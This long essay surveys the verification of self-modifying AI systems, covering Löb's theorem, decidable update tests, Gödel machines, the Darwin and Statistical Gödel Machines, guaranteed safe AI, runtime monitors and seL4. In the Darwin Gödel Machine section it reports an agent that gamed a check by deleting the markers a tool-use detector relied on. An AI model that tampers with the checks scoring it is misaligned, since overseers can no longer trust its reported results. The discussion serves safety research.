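2. If "if A then B" and A both equal 1, then so does B, by the laws of Boolean algebra.
3. If {A} = 1, then {{A} = 1} = 1, for the same reason as in the first condition.

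"Valid implies true" holds as well. For every sentence A,

{A} = 1 → A,

because a valid sentence holds whatever values the uninterpreted constants have. In a theory covered by Löb's theorem, it would follow that every sentence is valid. In NSO it does not follow. For "c₁ = 0", the conditional from validity to truth is valid, but the sentence itself isn't. So Löb's theorem is false for NSO.

The proof fails at its second line, which needs a sentence D equivalent to "if {D} = 1, then c₁ = 0". If {D} were 1, D would be equivalent to "c₁ = 0", which isn't valid, so {D} would not be 1. If {D} were not 1, the condition "{D} = 1" would be false, so D would be valid and {D} would be 1. So NSO has no such D.

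NSO can also express that a contradiction is inconsistent, for example by {0 = 1} = 0, and its decision procedure evaluates this sentence as true. According to Asor, adding NSO's own sentences as values preserves decidability and therefore consistency. This does not conflict with Gödel's second theorem, which applies only to theories with enough arithmetic to describe their own proofs.

If "known" is replaced with "valid", NSO satisfies the axioms of S5, the logic that collapses once self-reference is added. Ahrenbach considers excluding self-referential sentences but rejects the idea because human-like agents can understand them. That objection is reasonable for a theory of human knowledge, but a cabinet controller that only has to check whether an update entails P doesn't need to understand such sentences.

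The exclusion does limit the controller, however. NSO cannot express the self-protecting rule R for the same reason that Löb's theorem fails there, so GS keeps the update test outside the versions it checks. A comment on Abram Demski's 2024 post *Seeking collaborators* favours a similar arrangement for AI research, with a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm. This level never changes, so it has no successor to approve. The comment's reason for fixing it is that this might make it easier to argue that a system will keep its desirable properties.

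The equation {A} = 1 is also about the meaning of A, not the software that evaluates it. NSO cannot express claims about how a program processes text, such as "This program gives the right answer for every sentence." Engineers who want to prove that claim need a richer theory, such as the higher-order logic of HOL4, and Löb's theorem applies to that theory.

### Checking a specification and trusting a reasoner

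Löb's theorem does not prevent a controller from checking a particular specification, even when the controller reasons in a theory with full arithmetic. Suppose the proposed successor follows the specification N: "open only to a nurse's card, and write the log entry before releasing the lock". To approve it, the controller has to prove that N entails P, and F can prove this directly. The proof never infers A from □A, because what the successor does depends on N, not on what anyone can prove.

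The obstacle arises when the successor's specification is "open whenever F proves that opening is safe". Only the successor's own reasoning then connects its actions to P, so the controller has to rely on that reasoning being sound. A designer can often restore the direct connection by combining the two rules, so that the successor reasons about when to open the cabinet but always writes the log entry first. If its reasoning goes wrong, it may open the cabinet at a bad moment, but it still logs the opening.

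This works because the order of two operations is easy to enforce. If P were "no patient receives a harmful combination of medicines", no simple constraint on the lock would guarantee it. The successor would have to reason about patients, doses and times, and the controller would again be relying on that reasoning. The controller could require a proof for each action and check it with F before the successor acts. This avoids the step from □A to A, but every proof has to be checked. A designer who wants the successor to act without such checks has to trust that F is sound without a proof from F, as mathematicians do when they use arithmetic.

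## Programs that rewrite themselves after a proof or a test

So far, someone outside the system has written each update, but a program can also write its own. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including its proof search, once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. Such proofs are very hard to find for complicated programs, so later designs accept a rewrite if the new version does well in tests.

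### The Gödel machine

The machine's initial program has two parts. A problem solver deals with the outside world, for example by running the hospital's cabinet, and it may do this badly at first. A proof searcher looks for useful rewrites of the whole program. The machine receives rewards as inputs, and its utility u is the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ].

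Here s is the contents of the machine's memory, Env is the state of its environment, r(t) is the reward at time t, and T is the end of the machine's lifetime.

The initial program also contains the axioms from which the searcher reasons. Besides arithmetic and probability theory, they describe

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the memory,
- the rewards, and the costs of computing and acting,
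- whatever the designer knows about the environment, which may be only a set of possible probability distributions,
- the initial program itself,
- the utility function.

The program can describe itself completely by including instructions for printing its own text, much as Quine's sentence does.

The searcher stores a proposed rewrite as a program called switchprog. A single bit, switchbit, determines whether switchprog runs. The machine may set this bit to 1 only after proving a target theorem, which has the form

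u[switchbit(t₁) = 1] > u[switchbit(t₁) = 0].

In words, running switchprog at time t₁ has higher expected utility than continuing with the present program, which would keep searching for other rewrites.

### From proposal to execution

Suppose the cabinet's controller is a Gödel machine, and one subroutine of its proof searcher takes twice as long as necessary. The machine could replace the subroutine as follows.

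1. The searcher tries out many short programs that write proofs, called proof techniques. It gives each one a share of the available time according to a probability fixed in advance, and shorter techniques get larger shares.
2. One technique writes a faster subroutine, with instructions for installing it, into switchprog.
3. The same technique builds a proof line by line. Each line is an axiom, a consequence of earlier lines or an observed fact about the memory, so the technique cannot insert an invalid step.
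4. An instruction named check tests whether the last line is a target theorem and whether enough time remains before t₁. If either test fails, the search continues.
5. If both succeed, check sets switchbit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and hands control to switchprog, which overwrites the old subroutine.

Schmidhuber proves that this search takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest proof technique would take alone. For a technique of 40 instructions, each chosen from two possibilities, that factor is about 2⁴⁰, or a trillion. The machine can rewrite its searcher to reduce the factor, but it must first find a proof that the change is useful.

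### What the machine optimizes

Schmidhuber's main theorem is that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that running it now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. This follows almost directly from the target theorem, because the utility of waiting already includes the value of every rewrite the searcher might find later. The machine therefore cannot prove that a mediocre rewrite is better than waiting if a much better one is about to appear.

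The theorem compares the rewrite only with programs the searcher would find, not with all possible programs. The result also depends on the utility function and the axioms. Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can be false. If they describe the cabinet's lock as faster than it is, the machine may prove a false target theorem and install a harmful rewrite. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, calls logical certainty an illusion for this reason. Proofs about the world depend on assumed probabilities, including the probability that the machine's memory is reliable.

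The machine also misses improvements that it cannot prove, as Schmidhuber acknowledges. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves more generally that no program that always gives an answer can be both a sound test, which accepts only improvements, and a complete one, which accepts all of them. This follows from Rice's theorem when a program's score is 0 or 1 and depends only on what the program computes. If the current program scores 0, a sound and complete test would accept exactly the programs that score 1, but Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide a nontrivial question about what arbitrary programs compute. Schmidhuber had already argued that the theorem matters little to a machine that encounters only finitely many events in its life. The theorem indeed does not apply to finite cases, but a finite question can still be too large to answer.

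### Higher utility and protected properties

The Gödel machine's target theorem does not mention the protected property P. Let P be "the controller logs every opening", and suppose the cabinet earns 1 point for each medicine it dispenses and loses 50 for each unlogged opening. A rewrite that speeds up the lock lets the cabinet dispense 20 more medicines a day but loses one log entry every ten days. The rewrite gains 20 points a day and loses 5 on average, so a Gödel machine could accept it. A test that requires the new version to entail P would reject it. But that test would accept a version that never opens the cabinet, which the Gödel machine would reject.

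Raising the penalty makes violations rarer but does not forbid them. If each unlogged opening loses C points, a rewrite that otherwise gains g points is still worthwhile when it causes fewer than g/C unlogged openings on average.

A designer could instead require a proof that the rewrite has higher utility and that P will hold from then on, including after later rewrites. A Gödel machine may change its own target theorem and utility function if the change is better by its present standards. If the proof did not cover later rewrites, one rewrite could therefore remove the requirement and the next could break P, as in double amendment.

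### Replacing the proof searcher

Schmidhuber argues that later rewrites will not be destructive because the machine makes its first rewrite only after proving it useful, taking into account all the later rewrites that the first one makes possible.

This specifies what the machine must prove but not how. A new searcher that finds proofs sooner would also install later rewrites sooner, but that helps only if those rewrites are good. The new searcher will have proved each of them good, but the Löbian obstacle prevents the present machine from concluding from this that they are good. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) show in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* that, in one model based on formal logic, naive agents cannot justify even obviously safe rewrites.

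Despite the obstacle, the optimality theorem still holds for every rewrite the machine makes, because the machine keeps its old searcher if it can't prove a target theorem. It may, however, make very few rewrites.

Some rewrites avoid the problem. The machine may be able to prove that the old and new proof searchers would install the same rewrites at the same moments, and that the new one leaves more time for the problem solver. Later rewrites then have the same effect on both sides of the comparison. The machine can also delete its searcher without trusting any future proofs. Schmidhuber gives the example of a task that only requires repeating one rewarding action forever, where searching for proofs wastes time.

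Hibbard points out that a Gödel machine maximizes utility, whereas Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents act only after proving that an action achieves a goal. That difference alone does not remove the Löbian obstacle, because a proof about utility must also account for how the successor will act on its own proofs.

Hibbard's stronger argument is that the universe can hold only a finite amount of information, by his estimate no more than 10¹²⁴ bits over the next trillion years. Statements about a successor and its surroundings therefore concern a finite domain, and he could find no analogue of Gödel's theorems for theories of finite domains. In principle, a large enough computer could settle such statements by checking every case, as with the warehouse robot's table. But he concedes that a real agent may lack the resources and have to search for proofs instead. Limiting the length of those proofs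 would not be enough to avoid the obstacle, because Critch's version of Löb's theorem covers programs with limited time to search.

### Attempts to build a Gödel machine

*A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2011) presented work on building the machine. In a MIRI interview, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), Steunebrink said he had written Sleight, a system in which a running program can inspect and change its own code, its variables and its record of unfinished subroutines. Sleight divides a program's work into tiny blocks, and the program can pause to examine itself between any two of them, about 50 million times a second on an ordinary desktop computer.

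Sleight provided a way to rewrite a program, but the part that would justify a rewrite was unfinished. Steunebrink was still encoding the rules by which Sleight executes programs, which a proof searcher would need as its hardware axioms. He did not yet know how well existing theorem provers would handle proofs about running code that includes the prover itself, and he named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle.

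No one seems to have built a complete Gödel machine. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says that a feasible implementation was elusive until agents that use large language models appeared. However, the best-known of those agents replace proof with testing, so they do not implement Schmidhuber's design.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped the proof requirement because they consider it impossible in practice to prove a benefit for most changes to an AI system. Their system starts with a coding agent made up of a language model and Python code that gives the model tools and organizes its work. The agent can edit this code, but not the language model or the procedure that selects and stores new versions. Each round has four steps.

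1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chance of selection increases with its test score, decreases with the number of offspring it already has, and is never zero.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which produces a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it does not run or has lost the ability to edit code, the system discards it.
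4. Otherwise the agent joins the archive, and the more promising agents attempt further tasks.

An agent can therefore join the archive even if it is worse than its parent. Zhang and colleagues allow this because a poor version can lead to a good one. Two ancestors of their best agent scored lower than their own parents.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The system did worse in two control runs, one in which the original agent wrote all the changes and one in which the system kept only the latest working version. The improvements also carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model the system had not used during its search. With that model, the original agent solved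 19.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the best new agent solved 59.5 percent.

One source of error in selecting agents by test score is chance. If an agent solves 40 percent of tasks in the long run, its score on a random sample of 60 has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so one agent can easily score higher than an equally good one by luck. Zhang and colleagues reduce this error by testing the strongest SWE-bench agents on 200 tasks.

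More tasks do not help with the other kind of failure, in which the score rises for the wrong reason. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits, kept a record of every change and found no harmful behaviour. But in a separate experiment on reducing false claims about tool use, an agent raised its score by removing the markers the detector used. It could do this because the evidence passed through code it was allowed to edit.

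### Judging a version by its descendants

An agent with a high score may still be bad at producing better agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), therefore rates an agent by how well its descendants perform. This measure is called clade-level metaproductivity, where a clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine is closer to Schmidhuber's target theorem, which also counts the effects of later rewrites. But it estimates those effects from test results, so its estimate can be wrong for an agent with few descendants. It also rewards a whole line of agents for exploiting a fault in the tests.

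*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine by putting the code that solves tasks and the code that generates changes in one editable program. An agent can then rewrite its own method of improvement, as a Gödel machine can rewrite its proof searcher. The agent avoids the Löbian obstacle because it does not have to prove anything about the new method, but it has no guarantee that the new method is better.

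### How errors accumulate

Suppose each accepted change has an independent 1 percent chance of breaking P. The chance that P survives 100 changes is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or about 37 percent. It falls below one half after 69 changes. A correct proof that every version entails P has no such decay, however many versions there are.

A designer who has to rely on tests can allow less risk for each successive change. Suppose the chance that change number k breaks P is at most

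0.02 / (k(k + 1)).

The first change still has a 1 percent allowance, but the second has only a third of a percent. Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the allowances for the first n changes add up to 0.02 × (1 − 1/(n + 1)), which is always less than 2 percent. The chance that at least one change breaks P is at most this sum, whether or not the failures are independent.

| Number of changes | P survives, with 1% risk per change | Allowance for the last change | P survives, with shrinking allowances |
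|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% | at least 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.018% | at least 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.0002% | at least 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.000002% | at least 98% |

These figures describe the risk from an accepted change, which can be much higher than the rate at which a test accepts harmful proposals. Suppose that of every 100 proposals, 90 are harmful and 10 are useful, and the test accepts 1 percent of the harmful ones and half of the useful ones. On average it accepts 0.9 harmful changes and 5 useful ones, so about 15 percent of the accepted changes are harmful.

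### Statistical Gödel Machines

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) use shrinking error allowances to decide when a system may adopt a change. The system first fixes the candidate, then compares it with the current version on fresh test cases. On attempt k, it adopts the candidate only if it passes a test that a candidate with no real improvement would pass with probability at most αₖ, the allowance for that attempt. The allowances add up to no more than a chosen limit δ, so the probability that the system ever adopts a change that fails to improve its expected score is at most δ, whatever mixture of proposals it receives. Rejected attempts also use up their allowances, since otherwise the system could keep trying until a bad candidate passed by chance.

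In one experiment, the system trained an image classifier and proposed changes to its learning rate, which controls how much each training step alters the model. It compared each candidate with the current version on 25,000 images drawn at random from a fixed pool. The first candidate got 3,941 images right that the current version got wrong, and the reverse happened on 954, so the system adopted the candidate. The next candidate had scored 0.43 percentage points higher during development, but on the fresh images the corresponding counts were 401 and 405, so the system rejected it.

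Wu and colleagues also ran 2,000 simulations of a program that adjusts its own settings for a numerical calculation. When the program adopted changes after a quick comparison on eight tasks, 76.5 percent of the runs included at least one change that was no improvement. None did with the statistical rule, but it needed about nine times as many comparisons. A simpler rule that allowed a 5 percent error on every change also made no mistakes, and it needed fewer comparisons than the statistical rule. The experiment supports careful testing but does not show that shrinking the error allowance is worth the extra comparisons.

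The guarantee also concerns the average score, not P. Even if a cabinet logs all 25,000 openings in a test, it could still miss up to about one opening in 8,300, at 95 percent confidence. The guarantee holds only if candidates cannot alter the test, the data or the record of used allowances. Wu and colleagues keep all three outside the part the system may change, much as GS keeps its update test outside the versions it checks.

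### Can improvement continue as the allowance shrinks?

A stricter test rejects more good changes. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that this eventually stops improvement if the test classifies changes by features that safe and unsafe changes share. Let δₙ be the chance that the test accepts an unsafe change at step n, and aₙ the chance that it accepts a safe one. He shows that

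aₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β,

where C and β are constants and β is less than 1. For example, if β is 0.75 and δₙ is 1/n², then aₙ is at most C/n^1.5. These values have a finite sum, so the expected number of useful changes is finite even if the system runs for ever. In Scrivens's calculation for a million steps, with the δₙ adding up to 1, a classifier accepts about 87 useful changes, while a method that proves changes safe accepts about 500,000.

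His example of such a method starts from a version known to be safe by a margin m. If a change of size d to the system's parameters alters its behaviour by at most L · d, every change smaller than m/L is safe. In a trial on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, this rule accepted 35.2 percent of the safe changes. However, the guarantee relied on an estimate of L, so it did not fully provide the certainty that is the advantage of a proof.

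The limit on classifiers assumes that the evidence about each change stays equally informative. Wu and colleagues prove a similar limit for tests whose evidence has bounded strength, and note that collecting more evidence can avoid it. By one of their formulas, about 10,700 comparisons are enough to detect an improvement of 5 percentage points with 90 percent probability at an error level of 1 percent. The error level for the hundredth change in the table above is about 5,000 times smaller, but about 21,100 comparisons are enough, only twice as many. Scrivens's result, a serious problem for a test with a fixed amount of evidence, is therefore a much smaller problem for a system that can run more tests.

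Improvement can also end because the score has a maximum. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), which is about changes to the code around a language model, considers a rule that accepts a change only if the evidence supports a gain of at least γ. If the maximum score is 1, the first version scores 0.5 and γ is 0.01, the system can correctly accept at most 50 changes. The rule guards against worthless changes but also rejects real improvements smaller than γ.

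### Changes that are harmful only in combination

Small losses can add up when a test compares each version only with the previous one. Wu and colleagues cite 2021 work by Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon on updates to medical software. If a hospital accepts any update that is at most 1 percentage point less accurate than the current version, 20 updates can make the software 20 points less accurate. Comparing every update with the original version as well would prevent this.

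Other losses do not show up in the score. Suppose the cabinet has two routines that each log every opening. Removing either one makes the controller slightly faster and leaves P true, but removing both makes P false. A test that requires P would accept the first removal and reject the second, while a test that measures only speed would accept both.

*Masked Erosion* (2026) examines how self-improving agents lose redundant safeguards in this way. Better statistics would not prevent the loss, because each gain in speed is real. Even the test for P lets the controller discard its spare routine, after which a single fault can stop the logging. A designer who wants to keep the spare has to protect it explicitly, for example by requiring every version to contain two independent logging routines.

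## What a passed check says about safety

Asor calls a language that can reject updates written in itself "a crucial ingredient in AI safety", and his abstract describes his results as necessary for any meaningful design of safe AI. "Ingredient" is the better description, and the claim of necessity is too strong. A controller that reasons in full arithmetic can also prove that a particular replacement entails P, and an engineer can run the test in a separate program, although neither method has Asor's guarantee that the test always gives an answer. A passed check is a theorem about a specification, and a claim about a real hospital or warehouse needs several further facts.

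### What the check proves

Suppose the controller tests a new specification N against the protected property P, and N passes. If the test itself is correct, then

for every time-compatible program that satisfies N, and for every sequence of inputs, P holds at every moment.

N is also realizable, so at least one such program exists. This covers infinitely many input sequences, which no amount of testing could do.

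However, the inputs and outputs are values in a formula. In the warehouse robot's rule "if h then not m", h is what the robot reads from its sensor and m is the command it sends to its motor. The warehouse cares about whether a human is really in the aisle, which we can call H, and whether the robot is really driving, which we can call M. To reach "if H then not M", we need a chain of three statements:

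1. If H then h.
2. If h then not m.
3. If not m then not M.

The check establishes only the second. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They write that without a mathematical model of a system's surroundings, we can verify how its outputs relate to its inputs but not what happens as a result.

### How a correct proof can fail to protect anyone

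P may not express what the designer wanted. The designer wants nobody to get hurt, but a robot with its motor off can still roll into someone. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy for harm can work well in ordinary situations but fail once a capable system optimizes against it, which is known as Goodhart's law. If a program searches for updates that speed up deliveries while preserving P, it may find one that makes the robot accelerate towards a crowded aisle, switch off its motor when the sensor detects someone, and coast through.

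The sensor may also be wrong. If it misses one person in a thousand and 200 people enter the aisle each day, the robot overlooks someone every five days on average. The proof remains correct, because h is false each time. If the robot had a second sensor with the same error rate and stopped when either one detected a person, it would overlook someone about once in 5,000 days, provided the sensors failed independently. They may not, because smoke can block two optical sensors at once.

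An accepted update can also make matters worse, as the case of smoke shows. The update "if a and not h then m", which turns the motor on when an alarm sounds and the aisle looks empty, passed every test, and nobody made a logical mistake. The old specification allowed the robot to stay still during a fire. Now it has to drive, and if smoke hides a person from the sensor, it may drive into them.

The running code and hardware also have to implement the specification. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* cites the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a tool called PropCheck to verify that bugs would not make the lander's software fail, but the proof did not cover a defective transistor or the landing itself. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. Removing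 all software failures would therefore lower the failure rate from about 50 to 40 percent.

Dickson also asks how a buyer can know that their machine is the one described in the proof. The wiring may differ from the design, or someone may have added a back door. Users of an internet service cannot inspect the machine at all.

Finally, a change may bypass the check. The self-protecting rule R preserves P through any number of updates only if every change goes through R. A technician who swaps the controller's storage card changes the specification without R checking the change. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose closing this gap with hardware that runs only programs that have a valid proof of compliance. They also propose "provable meta-contracts", which restrict how other rules may change, and sensors that erase a device's cryptographic keys when they detect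 tampering. They acknowledge that an attacker could deliberately trigger such a defence to disable the device. In the hospital, someone could lock the ward out of its medicines by shaking the cabinet.

Some of these gaps can be given a number. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a system that provably meets its specification for n steps according to a model that is wrong with probability at most ε per step. The system then meets the specification in reality with probability at least

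(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the chance of failure at each step, ε, is 1 in 10,000, the chance of no failure is about 99 percent over 100 steps but only 37 percent over 10,000. One proposal is to verify a system for a limited period, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless it passes again. This helps if each new check uses fresh observations to correct the model. If ε stays the same, a hundred periods of 100 steps carry the same total risk as one period of 10,000.

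### Losing what nobody protected

The update test protects only what P entails. Let V be something the hospital values but P does not entail, and suppose P is realizable. Then a specification consisting of P alone passes the test, since it is realizable and entails P. Adopting it removes the guarantee of V.

Let P be "the controller logs every opening" and let V be "the nurses on duty can always get a patient's medicine within ten minutes". A reviewer would probably notice a proposal to replace all the rules with P, but losing V over several updates is harder to see. Suppose two nurses work at night and the hospital receives two proposals.

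1. Between midnight and six, the cabinet opens only to two nurses' cards presented together.
2. After a nurse's card has opened the cabinet, it does not work again for an hour.

With only the first rule, the nurses can open the cabinet together as often as needed. With only the second, each can open it once an hour, which is enough if no more than two patients an hour need medicine. With both rules, the first opening blocks both cards, so a second patient may have to wait an hour. Each update preserves P, because adding a constraint never removes an entailed property. The specification also remains realizable, because always keeping the cabinet shut satisfies it.

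This loss would occur even if every check were perfect, unlike errors in statistical tests, which accumulate by chance. The hospital could add V to P, but it would have to think of V first, and it could not later relax V through ordinary updates.

An easier precaution is to show people what an update changes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could generate cases in which two candidate specifications differ. For a language like GS, a solver could do some of this by searching for a history that the old specification permits and the new one forbids. After the second proposal, it might produce a night on which two patients need medicine twenty minutes apart. A nurse would recognize the problem immediately, even if nobody had written V down. But the solver might just as well produce one of many harmless differences, so someone still has to choose which cases to examine.

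### Rice's theorem and the cost of a decidable language

The hospital might prefer to accept updates written in an ordinary programming language and test the programs directly. Rice's theorem, which also limits tests for self-improvement, rules out a general test of this kind. For P, the argument is as follows.

1. Suppose a test T always determines correctly whether a program logs every opening.
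2. Take any program Q. Write a new program that keeps the cabinet shut while it runs Q and, if Q ever finishes, opens the cabinet once without logging it.
3. The new program logs every opening exactly when Q never finishes.
4. Applying T to the new program would therefore determine whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every Q.

The theorem applies to a test that must give a correct answer for every program. A controller can avoid this limit by rejecting any program it cannot decide, which loses some good updates but admits no bad ones. It can also require the sender to supply a proof with the program. George Necula introduced this method, called proof-carrying code, in the 1990s. Checking a proof is easy, even when finding it is very hard. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a 300-line Python checker for the proof language Metamath whose running time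 is proportional to the length of the proof.

Asor's solution is to restrict the language, which limits what it can express. For example, a safe dose may depend on a patient's weight multiplied by an amount per kilogram, but NSO has no multiplication of numbers. Adding full whole-number arithmetic would make the language undecidable. It stays decidable if numbers are limited to a fixed range, as in Tau's bitvectors, though the calculations can become very large.

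*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) notes that, for a common type of neural network, the question of whether some input produces a forbidden output is decidable but NP-complete. Exact methods do not scale to the largest models. Young reports in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified forms of the problem of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete. These are worst-case results. Testing a set of Boolean rules for consistency is also NP-complete, yet modern solvers often do it quickly.

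A more basic problem is that nobody can write "there is a human in this picture" as a formula about pixels, so there is no formal property to check the network against. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifying the whole system instead. Engineers can define what it means for a car to avoid a collision even if they cannot define correct object recognition. The proof then has to allow for the recognizer's errors, so engineers still need to know how often it fails.

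Tegmark and Omohundro also use logic to argue that safety requires proof. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that holds in every model of some axioms has a proof from those axioms. They conclude that, because computers have finitely many states, any safety property without a proof can be violated, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find out how. This is correct if the axioms completely describe a finite machine, because a proof could go through every state. But a machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a property can hold even if nobody ever finds a proof short enough to write down. And if the axioms describe the machine incompletely, the violation may occur only in a model that does not match the real machine. Failure to find a proof is therefore a reason for caution, but it is not evidence that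 the system has a flaw.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for designs with three components. A world model describes how a system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. The world model is the main component that Asor's update test lacks.

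The robot in the smoke shows what a world model contributes. Let k mean that the robot detects smoke, and suppose that it always does so correctly. The world model is

if H and not k, then h.

In this model, the sensor detects every human in clear air, and its behavior in smoke is unspecified. The property to prove is now "if H then not m", which is about real people rather than sensor readings.

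The original rule, "if h then not m", does not entail this property even with the world model, because a human in the smoke may go undetected while the motor runs. The proof fails, so the designer can find the problem before the robot enters the aisle. If the designer adds "if k then not m", the proof succeeds. When there is smoke, the new rule stops the motor, and when there is none, the sensor detects the human and the old rule stops the motor. The controller would now reject the update "if a and not h then m", because an alarm with smoke and no detected human would require the motor to be both on and off.

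*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls this world model a sound overapproximation. It permits everything that can really happen, and perhaps more, so whatever we prove from it holds in reality. It does not need to predict exactly what will happen. For example, a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct without giving the exact temperature.

It is easy to make a model sound if it rules out very little. If the robot's model allowed the sensor to miss anyone at any time, it would be sound, but the robot could satisfy "if H then not m" only by never moving. A useful model has to rule out enough possibilities for the system to do its work, without ruling out any that occur. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the claim that such models are feasible "risible".

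Whether the critic is right depends on the property being checked. For a warehouse robot, it may be enough to assume that people move no faster than a sprinter. That limits where they can be a second later, so nobody has to predict what they will do. A limit on running speed doesn't help to model human psychology, though. Another commenter on the same post asks how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of it, or specify that an AI system will not exploit it, and nobody in the exchange offers such a model.

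### Disagreement over what is feasible

Dickson's main example is DNA synthesis. Tegmark and Omohundro want machines that produce DNA only with a proof that it is safe. Dickson argues that to predict precisely how a new virus affects people, we would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. We would also need to measure the body's initial state, and mapping one millionth of a human brain took several years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds also describes such proofs as far beyond the state of the art in biology.

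A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that the proposals are narrower than this, because proving that a machine cannot synthesize certain listed pathogens doesn't require simulating a body. Dalrymple and colleagues give that example, but they also describe a system that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set bound, using a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. Dickson's objection is strong against the second proposal but weak against the first, which only requires comparing a sequence with a list. However, the list would not contain new pathogens, which are part of what worries him.

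Dickson also writes that supporters expect to guarantee failure rates of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe replies that the approach requires only a quantified risk, since a specification may include probabilities. The 2024 paper does accept a proven upper limit on the probability of harm. Tegmark and Omohundro's earlier paper is more ambitious and presents proof as the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. But even a probability bound depends on a reliable model, as much as a guarantee of zero failures does. A proof that the robot hits someone at most once in a million hours can't be relied on if it assumes too low an error rate for the sensor.

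*On Controllability of AI* (2020), a survey of arguments that advanced AI may be uncontrollable, quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's broader concern that a proof based on current physics may lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. This seems a minor risk for ordinary machines. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that present theories are extremely reliable within known limits, and a specification can require the system to stay within those limits. They also acknowledge that physics alone does not determine whether a molecule is poisonous, since that also depends on facts about human cells.

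Supporters also propose checking the model's assumptions while the system runs. A monitor compares observations with the model's predictions and, if they disagree, hands control to a simpler backup. In one design, the black-box simplex architecture, the verifier checks over a short period that the backup could still bring the system to safety, so it does not have to prove that the advanced controller will always be safe. The GS fixed point similarly permits only outputs from which the system can continue.

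Monitoring is useful even if the guarantee is real, because the guarantee is conditional and the monitor tests its conditions. This answers the commenter who dismissed sound models, who approves of monitoring but thinks a real guarantee would make it pointless. A more serious weakness is that the monitor needs its own evidence. If both sensors miss the person in the aisle, the monitor has nothing to compare. The backup must also be safe, which is easy for a robot that can stop but harder for a medicine cabinet, where staying shut and opening to everyone are both dangerous.

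### What seL4 shows

Systems already in use are the best evidence that conditional guarantees are worth having. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which parts of memory. Its developers have proved that its C code behaves as its specification describes and, for some processors, that the compiled machine code does too. They have also proved that, in a correctly configured system, one program cannot alter another's data without authorization.

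seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains unproved. The developers assume the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. They assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware and that it works as their model predicts. Devices that can write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in the model, and the developers know that others exist, such as differences in timing.

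The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in its roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since it completed the main proof in 2009. Over the same period, small defects appeared in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware. These are the developers' own figures, but we would expect this pattern if the proofs were correct, since failures occurred only where the proofs did not apply.

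This record supports the defenders of bounded guarantees. If the hospital ran its controller on seL4, a faulty network program could not overwrite the specification in memory, which would block one way of bypassing the update test. The record also fits Dickson's argument, because seL4's theorems concern memory and processor instructions, not bodies or aisles. The project continues to run tests on verified code, partly because a proof cannot show whether the specification describes what the developers intended.

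Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software of this kind, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree, since they recommend proof alongside testing and other methods. They also expect partial successes, such as secure logins and reliable remote switches, to be useful even if their most ambitious proposals fail.

### Proven rules around a learned model

Some designers leave the learned model unverified and put a small set of explicit rules around it. A language model might suggest a drug, while the rules stop the system from recommending it to a patient taking a conflicting medicine. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?*, a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, tests how well different methods find faults in such rules.

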